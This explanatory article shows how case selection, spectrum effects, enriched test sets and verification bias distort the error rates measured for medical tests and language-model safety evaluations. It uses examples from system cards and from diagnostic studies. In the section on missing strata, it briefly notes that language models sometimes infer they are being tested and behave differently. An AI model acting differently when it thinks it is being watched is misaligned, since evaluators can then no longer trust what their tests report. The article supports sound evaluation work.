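# How case selection in AI evaluations shapes conclusions about deployment safety

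## What an error rate on test cases says about use

Case selection is the choice of items on which to test an artificial intelligence (AI) system in order to judge how it will perform in use. Developers, regulators and independent researchers run AI systems on collections of medical records, images, exam questions or conversations, and report the share of wrong or harmful outputs as an error rate. The rate depends on both the system and the collection. The same chatbot can fail in one of every six conversations in one test and in fewer than one in a thousand in another. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have worked on this problem since the 1970s. It now matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their developers cite test results as grounds for release.

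A *case* is one item in a test, such as a patient record or a conversation. The *target population* is every case the system will meet in the use that a claim is about. If the claim is that a chatbot gives safe advice about symptoms, the target population is every conversation about symptoms that people will have with it. Nobody can test all of those, so only some cases enter the test set. The *selection rule* is whatever determines which ones, whether or not anyone planned it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of one of the models behind ChatGPT, includes a test of factual accuracy that uses conversations users had flagged as containing errors. Whatever leads users to flag a conversation is therefore part of that test's selection rule. A *stratum* (plural *strata*) is a group of similar cases, such as all patients with mild disease or all requests about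 drug doses.

### The rate as a weighted average

Any error rate over a set of cases is an average over its strata:

R = Σ w(s) × e(s)

Here w(s) is the share of cases in stratum s, and e(s) is the system's error rate within that stratum. The shares add up to one. They form the test mix in a test and the deployment mix in actual use, and these two mixes are rarely alike.

Take an invented system that fails on 0.1% of easy cases, 2% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones.

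| Stratum | Error rate | Deployment mix | Test mix | Easy cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Medium | 2% | 9% | 30% | 0% |
| Hard | 20% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| **Overall rate R** | | **0.47%** | **12.6%** | **0.1%** |

Easy cases contribute 0.09 percentage points to the failure rate in deployment, medium cases 0.18 and hard cases 0.20. Hard cases are only 1% of the total but cause more than two fifths of the failures. All three overall rates are correct averages for the same system, but as estimates of the failure rate in deployment, the rate from the test mix is too high by a factor of 27 and the rate from the easy set is too low by a factor of almost five.

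The mix of cases can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a second system fails on 0.5%, 2% and 10% of cases in the three strata. On the test mix it fails on 6.7% of cases, compared with 12.6% for the first system, so it looks much safer. But in deployment it fails about one and a half times as often, on 0.73% of cases compared with 0.47%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, calculate how much a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. They place each of the n questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and give it a weight of 1/n, which avoids dividing the questions into strata. Let L be the fastest rate at which the performance gap between the two models changes along the scale. Let W be the average distance one would have to move the benchmark's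 weight to turn its mix into the target mix, the one expected in use. The gap measured on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the target mix by at most L × W. If the gap on the target mix is larger than that, both mixes rank the models in the same order. The bound requires a target mix, and usually nobody has written one down. Sun and colleagues therefore compared 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, and ten were off by at least a tenth of the scale. Those ten weight some difficulties heavily, which is a fault only if the intended use weights them differently.

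OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 show how much an error rate on test cases can differ from the rate in use. The model's card includes results on deliberately hard conversations, built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. In the harassment category, 82.2% of outputs were acceptable, so about 18% were not. OpenAI warns in the card that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic". It also took conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and graded the results. About 0.056% of turns were potential harassment violations, a rate some 300 times lower. The difficulty of the test cases probably accounts for only part of that gap. Most ChatGPT users are asking about something unrelated to harassment, so only a tiny share of traffic gives the model a chance to make this kind of error.

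The two measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.047% of the preceding model's outputs on representative traffic violated the harassment policy. From that model to GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the hard set fell from 21% to 18%, while the estimate for representative traffic rose. Someone who had only the hard set would have reported an improvement. Both changes are small, and the traffic behind the two estimates came from different periods, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 behaves worse in use.

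Three months later OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 figure. OpenAI had changed its procedure considerably in between, so the drop doesn't show a sixfold gain in safety. When it ran both models through the new procedure, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each, on average.

The GPT-5.4 card adjusts for difficult test cases by dividing by a constant in a test of gender stereotypes, which compares replies to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose the more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten. The result is less misleading than the raw score, but a fixed divisor assumes that the test mix inflates every model's rate by the same factor. In the invented example above, the right divisor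 is 27 for the first system and 9 for the second.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

In medicine, the usual strata are people who have a condition and people who do not. *Prevalence* is the share who have it. If 100 of 10,000 patients at a clinic have skin cancer, the prevalence is 1%. Sorting people into these groups requires a *reference standard*, the procedure assumed to give the correct answer. The reference standard for skin cancer is a biopsy. For the safety of a chatbot's replies, it is often a second language model with written grading instructions, and its grades can be wrong. For example, GPT-5.5's score for hateful content was 0.868, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, although its policies permit such translations.

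*Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that a test detects. If an AI system flags 90 of the 100 cancers, its sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of true negatives that it clears: 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy patients, say, or 95%. With prevalence p, the weighted average becomes

R = p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

which gives an error rate of 5.05% at this clinic.

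A patient whose scan the system has flagged wants to know something else, namely how likely the flag is to be right. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that really have the condition:

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

At the clinic, the system flags 90 patients with cancer and 495 without, so its positive predictive value is 15%. An enriched test set deliberately includes a higher proportion of positive cases than occurs in use. On an enriched set of 5,000 patients with cancer and 5,000 healthy patients, the same system flags 4,500 and 250 respectively, and its positive predictive value rises to 95%. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as the mix changes, but in real patients they often change too.

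### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Testers have a good reason to choose unrepresentative cases when they want to see what a model does under stress, in situations that hardly ever arise. A test set for this purpose is a *stress test*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes this goal of pre-release testing from that of predicting how often a model will misbehave in use.

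With a budget of 1,000 cases for the first invented system, the goals conflict. A random draw from the deployment mix would contain about ten hard cases and produce around five failures. Five failures in 1,000 put the true rate between roughly 0.16% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That is a usable estimate, but five examples don't give an engineer much to learn from. The test mix would produce about 126 failures, which is plenty to study, but its overall failure rate wouldn't apply to any actual use.

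*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on real systems by comparing 15 methods for picking test suites of 50 to 200 cases from large collections. One of the systems was a malware detector that classifies 99.23% of some 21,000 Android apps correctly. Suites drawn at random for this detector contained 0.25 errors on average, and most contained none, yet the share correct in the suite came within 0.71 percentage points of the true accuracy. Another method picks the inputs that are most surprising given the system's training data. Its suites contained 88 errors on average, and the share correct differed from the true accuracy by 77 points. Across all 22 classification settings, this method found the most errors, about 105 per suite, but its accuracy estimates were off by 73 points, compared with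 2 points for random selection. All these estimates use the unweighted share correct in each suite.

Even if the error rate on a hard test set doesn't match the rate in use, it might still show whether a new model will do better or worse than the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, tested this on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Prompts on which earlier models had failed predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time. The comparison covers only disallowed content and one developer's models, but it is evidence against the common practice of relying on hard sets to compare models.

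Representative cases can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Evaluators have to look for such failures using cases chosen because failure is likely or would do serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests for users under 18, built from some of the most challenging examples in real traffic, and cautions against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use.

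### Missing strata and error rates that move

A failure in a stress test shows that the system can fail in that way, whatever the mix of test cases. The absence of failures is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from test results: enough cases to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and good behaviour that carries over beyond the exact wordings in the test.

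The first condition has a simple formula. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test produces no failures, the value of p at which that chance drops to 5% is an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%. This bound holds only for the mix of requests from which those 520 cases came. Kaur argues that all of a system's failures might lie in one kind of request that almost never occurs in the test but makes up almost all of the use. The test would then very likely produce no failures, and the system would fail nearly every time in deployment. Nobody expects a gap that extreme, but the example shows that a test without failures puts no limit on the deployment failure rate unless there is a reason to think the two mixes are related.

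Kaur also compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 for textual similarity with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users. People who set out to misuse a model may write much more like the test sets, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of their requests to compare.

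A wrong mix of test cases is easier to correct than a missing stratum. A tester who has measured e(s) in every stratum and knows the deployment shares can correct the weighted average by using those shares as weights, although rare failures require some care. A stratum with no test cases has no e(s) to weight. If the first invented system had never been tested on hard cases, which make up 1% of use, the tester would know only that easy and medium cases contribute 0.27 percentage points to the deployment rate and hard cases between 0 and 1, for a total between 0.27% and 1.27%. Calculating even this range requires knowing that hard cases exist and how common they are.

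Such holes are common in benchmarks. Developers track their models with AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. Sun and colleagues found that in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the five widest gaps between questions of neighbouring difficulty take up about half of the difficulty scale. A model's ability could change considerably within one of those gaps without any change in its score.

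Selection can also change e(s) itself, because a stratum is only a rough grouping and the hard cases in a test may be harder than the hard cases in use. Language models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, as Williams and colleagues note. Suppose the first invented system failed on 5% of hard cases in the test and 20% in use. Even with every stratum covered and every weight correct, the calculation would give an error rate of 0.32% when the true rate is 0.47%, and the test data would not reveal the discrepancy.

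## How the mix of severe and mild cases changes measured accuracy

The clinic calculation above kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while the share of patients with cancer rose from 1% to 50%. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, gave the classic account of why that assumption fails. A test may look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of patients, both with the disease and without it. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which doctors had greeted with optimism and then lost faith in. Researchers now use the terms *spectrum effect* and *spectrum bias* to describe how a test's sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of severe, mild and look-alike cases.

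### Cases near the cut-off

Many diseases are diagnosed by a cutoff on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes if their true fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre, but a doctor sees only a measured value, which varies around the true one. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone whose true value is 7.25 then has a 31% chance of measuring below the cutoff and being missed. For someone at 9.0, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Among healthy people, someone at 6.75 has a 31% chance of a false alarm, while someone at 5.0 has almost none.

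Sensitivity is the average of these chances over everyone who has the condition, so it depends on where those people fall on the scale. If 80% of a general practice's diabetic patients are at 7.25 and 20% are at 9.0, the meter's sensitivity there is 75%. In a hospital with the proportions reversed, the same meter's sensitivity is 94%. This is the weighted average from the previous section, applied only to people who have the condition.

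Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, list the conditions under which sensitivity and specificity would stay constant. Either the test is perfect, or the disease is present or absent with nothing in between and the test errs equally often in people with and without it. Few tests meet these conditions, because measurements contain error, two readers may judge the same scan differently, and other diseases can produce the same signal. For example, the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide rises in heart failure, but it can also rise in kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension.

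### Two simulations and a doctor's decision

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect with a cut-off of 7 and an imperfect measurement of the underlying trait. In their first simulation, the trait follows a bell curve, and they shift the whole curve up or down to change how many people have the disease. When only 2.3% have it, most cases are mild and lie just above the cut-off, so sensitivity is low. Most healthy people lie far below the cut-off, so specificity is high. When 49.6% have the disease, the cut-off runs through the thickest part of the curve. Many healthy people then lie just below it, which lowers specificity, but more of the sick lie well above it, which raises sensitivity. Both measures varied by about 30% over the range they tested.

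The second simulation uses a curve with two humps, one of healthy people and one of sick people, with few people near the cut-off between them. At a prevalence of 20%, this population gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve. The overall error rate is 1.2% for the two-humped curve and 7% for the single bell curve. Since prevalence is the same in both populations, this almost sixfold difference comes from the number of people near the cut-off.

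To show how this affects a medical decision, Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. The doctor finds two published evaluations. The first is a *case-control study*, in which researchers recruit people with the condition from one source and people without it from another. Its 40 infected patients came from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic, and its 60 controls came from the orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second study tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

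About 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. Per 1,000 such patients, the two studies predict:

| | Case-control study | Cross-sectional study |
|---|---|---|
| Infections found | 97 | 72 |
| Infections missed | 3 | 28 |
| False alarms | 27 | 72 |
| **Chance that a positive result is right** | **78%** | **50%** |

A doctor who trusted the first study would expect about one in five antibiotic prescriptions based on the test to be needless, while a doctor who trusted the second would expect one in two. Both columns already use the correct prevalence. Using the local prevalence to calculate positive predictive value therefore only partly corrects the estimate, because the sensitivity and specificity came from different patients.

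### The clearly sick and the clearly healthy

The first study in that example chose both its infected patients and its controls poorly. Infected people who see a hospital specialist are likely to be sicker than those who see a family doctor, so the test detects their infections more easily. The controls are orthopaedic patients, who mostly have nothing wrong with their throats. The doctor needs a test that can tell a bacterial sore throat from a viral one, but the control group includes hardly any viral sore throats that the test could mistake for bacterial ones.

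Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the patients in case-control studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Using such patients raises measured sensitivity, and using such controls raises measured specificity. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the problem to starting with people whose disease status is already known, who tend to be those whose status was easy to determine. In practice, doctors test people whose status is unknown.

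Researchers can also leave out the middle of the spectrum without recruiting from two places. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. When researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn, scans by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not do this reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities from 91.8% to 100%, perhaps because they left out complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan or ambiguous results. Researchers can also lose cases after the test, for example by dropping unreadable scans of the heart's arteries. In a meta-analysis that Pavlou and colleagues cite, counting every unreadable scan as an error gave an area under the curve, a summary of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, of 0.93. Other ways of handling those scans, such as dropping them, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

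Look-alikes also matter for language models. OpenAI's grader marked GPT-5.5 down for translations that looked like violations but were permitted. A test of the grader using only blatant hate speech and cooking questions would not have revealed this fault.

### The size of the effect in published studies

Reviewers who compare many studies need one number that combines sensitivity and specificity. They usually take the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

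DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 16. To measure the effect of a design flaw, reviewers divide the DOR in studies that have the flaw by the DOR in studies of the same test that do not.

Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, did this for 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that compared diseased people with a separate control group had DORs three times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For the test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, tripling the DOR would raise both to 87%. This inflation is substantial, but much smaller than in the family doctor example, where the two studies have DORs of about 1,045 and 30, a factor of 35. Usher-Smith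 and colleagues took those values from their simulations, so the example illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to its typical size. Lijmer and colleagues also found that DORs were 1.4 times as high when a study did not describe its population.

Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* summarises a later review of meta-analyses that separated case-control studies by type. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patient groups. Very few studies had this design, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37. Other case-control studies gave about the same accuracy as studies of ordinary patient groups. If that holds up, recruiting cases and controls separately does little in itself to inflate measured accuracy, and the inflation comes from selecting severe cases and healthy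 controls.

Case-control studies are an extreme form of selection, but the mix of patients also varies among studies that recruit normally. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence in about one in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar analysis of 6,909 studies, none of them case-control. It ranked the studies within each meta-analysis by prevalence and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter, and the odds of correctly identifying a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity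 in the low-prevalence studies would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the high-prevalence ones.

These changes are in the directions we would expect from the sliding bell curve. Changing the proportion of sick patients without changing the kinds of patients would not have this effect, so prevalence is probably a proxy for severity and for how many healthy patients resemble sick ones. Murad and colleagues note another possible cause, errors in the reference standard, which distort measured accuracy by different amounts at different prevalences. They could not separate the two explanations with their data, partly because only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they used discussed the spectrum effect.

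### Aortic stenosis from electrocardiograms

All of this evidence concerns medical tests in general, and most of it compares studies that differ in many ways. *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more controlled experiment on an AI system at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The system uses a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The reference standard was an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the narrowing directly.

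Tseng and colleagues had paired ECGs and echocardiograms for 258,607 adults, and used half for training, a tenth for tuning and the rest for testing. The 102,926 people in the test group were representative of the hospital's range: 88.1% had no stenosis, 8.1% mild, 1.2% moderate and 2.5% severe. The researchers trained one neural network on the full range of cases, the whole-spectrum cohort, to separate severe stenosis from everything else. For a second network, they built an extreme-spectrum cohort by removing everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, a leaking aortic valve, or a leaking or narrowed mitral valve, so that the network had to separate severe stenosis from none. For each network, they picked the cut-off score that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the tuning data. Then they tested each network on both cohorts.

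The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the network scores a random patient with severe stenosis higher than a random patient without it.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spectrum | Whole spectrum | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extreme spectrum | Extreme spectrum | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extreme spectrum | Whole spectrum | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |
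| Whole spectrum | Extreme spectrum | 0.88 | not reported | not reported |

The second and third rows show the same network on two sets of cases. A developer who had only the extreme cohort would have reported a specificity of 84%, but on the full range of patients it was 73%, while sensitivity barely changed. In the whole-spectrum test group, that 11-point drop means roughly 11,000 more false alarms, and the chance that a flagged patient has severe stenosis falls from 12% to about 7%. The extreme cohort inflated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 2.1, near the lower end of the interval that Lijmer and colleagues found. Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest and think doctors might still find such a network useful. To check whether cohort size explained the difference, they shrank the whole-spectrum cohort to match the extreme one, and the AUC stayed at 0.87.

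Mild and moderate stenosis cannot account for the whole drop in specificity. A specificity of 73% means about 27,000 false alarms, and the test group contained only 9,555 people with mild or moderate disease. Even if the network had flagged all of them, more than 17,000 false alarms would remain among the 90,763 people with no stenosis, a rate of 19%, compared with 16% in the extreme cohort. The excess most likely comes from the other group that Tseng and colleagues had removed, people with different valve problems. They have no stenosis, but their ECGs may resemble those of people who do.

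The last row of the table is harder to explain. If clear-cut cases are simply easier, the whole-spectrum network should also have scored much better on the extreme cohort, yet its AUC was 0.88 there and 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both) on the whole spectrum. Tseng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the loss arises only when a network trained on extremes is tested on the full range. It also suggests that an extreme test set inflates the scores of some systems more than others. The network trained on extremes leads by 0.03 on the extreme cohort but trails by 0.01 on the whole spectrum, so anyone choosing between the two on the extreme cohort would have picked the one that does slightly worse on the full range of cases.

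Even the whole-spectrum cohort of Tseng and colleagues excluded patients whose measurements disagreed with the physician's written conclusion, and many of those are probably borderline cases. It also excluded patients with pacemakers, because an artificial rhythm can hide what the ECG would otherwise show. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, describes four networks built to detect a weak heartbeat from the ECG, and all four did worse on paced rhythms. The 81% figure may therefore be somewhat too high for an ordinary hospital.

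The sensitivity of a related ECG network from the same clinic depended on how severe the patients' stenosis was. The network looks for moderate and severe stenosis together, and its overall sensitivity was about 75%. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that it missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones, so its sensitivity would have been 83% in a test with only severe cases and 68% in one with only moderate cases.

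### Enriched sets in screening

Screening studies have a practical reason to depart from the natural mix of cases, since few of the people screened have the disease. Suppose that 6 of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer. A study that needed 150 cancers would have to include 25,000 consecutive women, and if it compared AI with a panel of radiologists, each radiologist would have to read 25,000 mammograms. With an enriched set of 150 mammograms showing cancer and 350 normal ones, each would read 500.

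Enrichment need not distort sensitivity or specificity. If the 150 cancers are a random draw from all those present among women at screening, and the 350 normal mammograms are a random draw from the rest, each group keeps its natural mix of easy and hard cases, and only the predictive values need correcting. Drawing cases from other sources can distort both measures. Cancers from a clinic for women who have already felt a lump tend to be larger than those in a screening programme, which raises sensitivity, while using cancers that radiologists overlooked the first time lowers it. Using only normal mammograms without cysts or other harmless changes raises specificity, and using mammograms from women whom the programme called back for a false alarm lowers it. A reader who knows only that a study was "enriched" can't tell how it selected its cases, or whether its figures are too high or too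 low.

Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without any. This must be a comparison of odds ratios, because no percentage could rise that far. The difference is much larger than the average factor of three for case-control studies. Results from women with symptoms would therefore be a very poor guide to how well the scan works in screening.

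For AI, the fullest discussion comes from tuberculosis screening, where programmes use software to read chest X-rays and decide who needs a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends such software for people aged 15 and over in certain settings. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and concluded that enriched sets and vendor-assembled sets may overstate accuracy in real screening. Vendors' collections can contain more obvious disease and better images than a mobile X-ray van produces. They may also lack some of the people found in a screening population, such as those with scars from earlier tuberculosis or other lung disease, which can cause false alarms, and older adults and people with HIV, in whom tuberculosis may look unusual. Nguyen and colleagues did not estimate how large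 the overstatement is. To address this uncertainty, the WHO asks each programme to run a short study on its own routine screening population before choosing a cut-off score.

### Bias or real variation

Researchers disagree about whether to call this difference in accuracy a "bias" or an "effect", and the choice affects what a developer should report. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, argued for "effect". "Bias" suggests a mistake that a better study would remove, whereas a test that finds 94% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones really does perform differently in the two groups. They wanted researchers to report accuracy separately for each group. Usher-Smith and colleagues agreed, and Pavlou and colleagues added that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Tseng and colleagues kept the word "bias" because a developer who tests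 on the extremes will overestimate how well the system performs on everyone else.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. The effect becomes a spectrum bias when it also changes the *likelihood ratios*, the factors by which a positive or a negative result multiplies the odds of disease, because a doctor who uses the overall figures will then misjudge the patient's risk. The positive ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and the negative ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

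One study measured the accuracy of cervical smears in 1,781 women, all of whom also had the reference examination. Among women who came for routine screening, 5% had disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred after an earlier abnormal smear, 62% had disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%. A positive smear at routine screening means about a 40% chance of disease, but applying the referral group's sensitivity and specificity to screening would give 12%. This error makes the test look worse than it is, so evaluating a test on patients who are sicker on average does not always make it look better.

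Part of the gap apparently arose because pathologists were more inclined to see disease in women they knew had been referred. When they read the same slides again without knowing the woman's history, specificity in the referral group rose from 60% to 77%. After adjustment for age and other factors, the setting no longer detectably affected the likelihood ratios.

Elie and Coste's distinction between an effect and a bias is less sharp than it looks. Together, the two likelihood ratios determine specificity, which equals (LR₊ − 1) / (LR₊ − LR₋), and therefore sensitivity. Any real change in sensitivity or specificity must therefore change at least one of the ratios. Whether an effect counts as a bias then depends on whether the change is big enough to detect or to matter for a decision.

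Separate accuracy figures for each group help a test's user only if the user can tell which group a case belongs to before running the test. A doctor knows a patient's age and symptoms and whether a colleague referred them. If accuracy varies with those, the doctor needs separate figures, because a single average can mislead. *Spectrum bias* (Willis, 2008) makes this complaint from the point of view of a general practitioner, who has one patient to assess and a published average over a broad population. Severity is different because it is often what the test is supposed to find out. The 84% specificity in the extreme-spectrum cohort is valid for people who have either severe stenosis or healthy valves, but only an echocardiogram can identify those people, and after an echocardiogram they don't need the ECG. When a feature can't be known before the test, a figure for each group helps researchers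 understand the system, but a claim about its use has to rest on a test set with the right mix of cases.

Separate accuracy figures for each group also require enough cases in each one, as Mulherin and Miller acknowledge. Of the 1,320 women in the routine screening group, only 70 had disease. The sensitivity estimate of 70% is based on those 70 women and has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 79%.

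## Referral and verification: which cases ever reach the test set

Medical test sets mostly contain people who got as far as a diagnosis. Suppose a man has a swollen, painful calf, which may mean a blood clot. He may wait for it to pass. If he sees a family doctor, the doctor may send him for an ultrasound scan, the reference standard for clots in the leg, or may tell him that he has pulled a muscle. The scan may be too unclear to read. A researcher who later gathers patients with scan results to test an AI system will find this man only if he saw a doctor, was sent for a scan and had a readable result. Some kinds of patient are more likely than others to get through each step, so together the steps select patients in a way that nobody planned.

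### Before the hospital

Most people treat themselves or consult a generalist, according to *Referral from primary to secondary care* in the *British Medical Journal*. The King's Fund (2010), an English health charity, estimated that about one in 20 consultations with a family doctor leads to a referral. Hospital records therefore cover a small and unusual share of family doctors' patients. Yet researchers evaluate most diagnostic tests in hospitals, as Vijfschagt, de Boer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining differences in diagnostic test accuracy between primary and secondary care*.

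Researchers usually expect referral to raise a test's sensitivity and lower its specificity through the spectrum effect, because referred patients with the disease are sicker and those without it had something that worried a doctor. If this were referral's only effect, a test moved from a hospital to a family practice would miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms.

Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, checked this against 156 studies of 13 tests, comparing patients before and after referral. None of the tests followed the expected pattern. Seven showed the reverse, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral. Two did better on both measures before referral, and four did worse on both. Sensitivity was 30 percentage points higher before referral for fits of coughing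 as a sign of whooping cough, and 22 points lower for ultrasound for sinusitis. Several of these differences could be due to chance, because many of the estimates come from a handful of studies with wide confidence intervals. But the results are hard to reconcile with any general rule about direction. The analysis by Murad and colleagues did find the expected link between prevalence and accuracy, perhaps because most of its studies took place in hospitals.

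Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mixed results. A family doctor who fears missing a melanoma may call a doubtful mole suspicious, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Hospital skin clinics may see more moles that are hard to classify. Staff who rarely do ultrasound scans may be worse at them. The studies described their settings too poorly to measure how much each factor contributes.

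An AI system with a fixed cut-off wouldn't apply the family doctor's caution, but it would still be used on different patients and by less practised staff. A developer with only hospital data therefore can't say whether the system will do better or worse in family practice, and there is no standard factor for adjusting the figures.

### Who receives the reference standard

Inside the hospital, doctors mostly order the reference standard for patients whose earlier tests suggest disease. A biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk, so it makes sense to spare people who probably don't need one. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, call this "good clinical practice but a bad starting point for diagnostic research". The distortion it causes is called *verification bias*.

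Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Everyone who tests positive then has a biopsy, but only a random 10% of those who test negative do.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, all biopsied | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Negative and biopsied | 2 | 81 | 83 |

A researcher who uses only the patients with a biopsy result finds that the test detected 80 of 82 ill people, a sensitivity of 97.6%, and cleared 81 of 171 healthy people, a specificity of 47.4%. The test appears to raise a false alarm in more than half of healthy people, when the true figure is one in ten. The inflated sensitivity is the more dangerous error for a claim about safety, since the test appears to miss about one ill patient in 40 when it actually misses one in five.

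Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the share of ill people among patients with a known diagnosis and applies that share to patients with the same test result but no diagnosis. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of patients who test positive and negative, and let q₊ and q₋ be the shares of ill people among those in each group who had the biopsy. Then

corrected sensitivity = n₊q₊ / (n₊q₊ + n₋q₋)

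corrected specificity = n₋(1 − q₋) / [n₋(1 − q₋) + n₊(1 − q₊)]

In the example, 2 of the 83 biopsied patients with a negative test were ill. If the same share of all 830 patients with a negative test were ill, the test missed about 20 patients, and the corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The other 810 would be healthy, so the corrected specificity is 810 / (810 + 90) = 90%. The method can also handle verification that depends on several results, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests.

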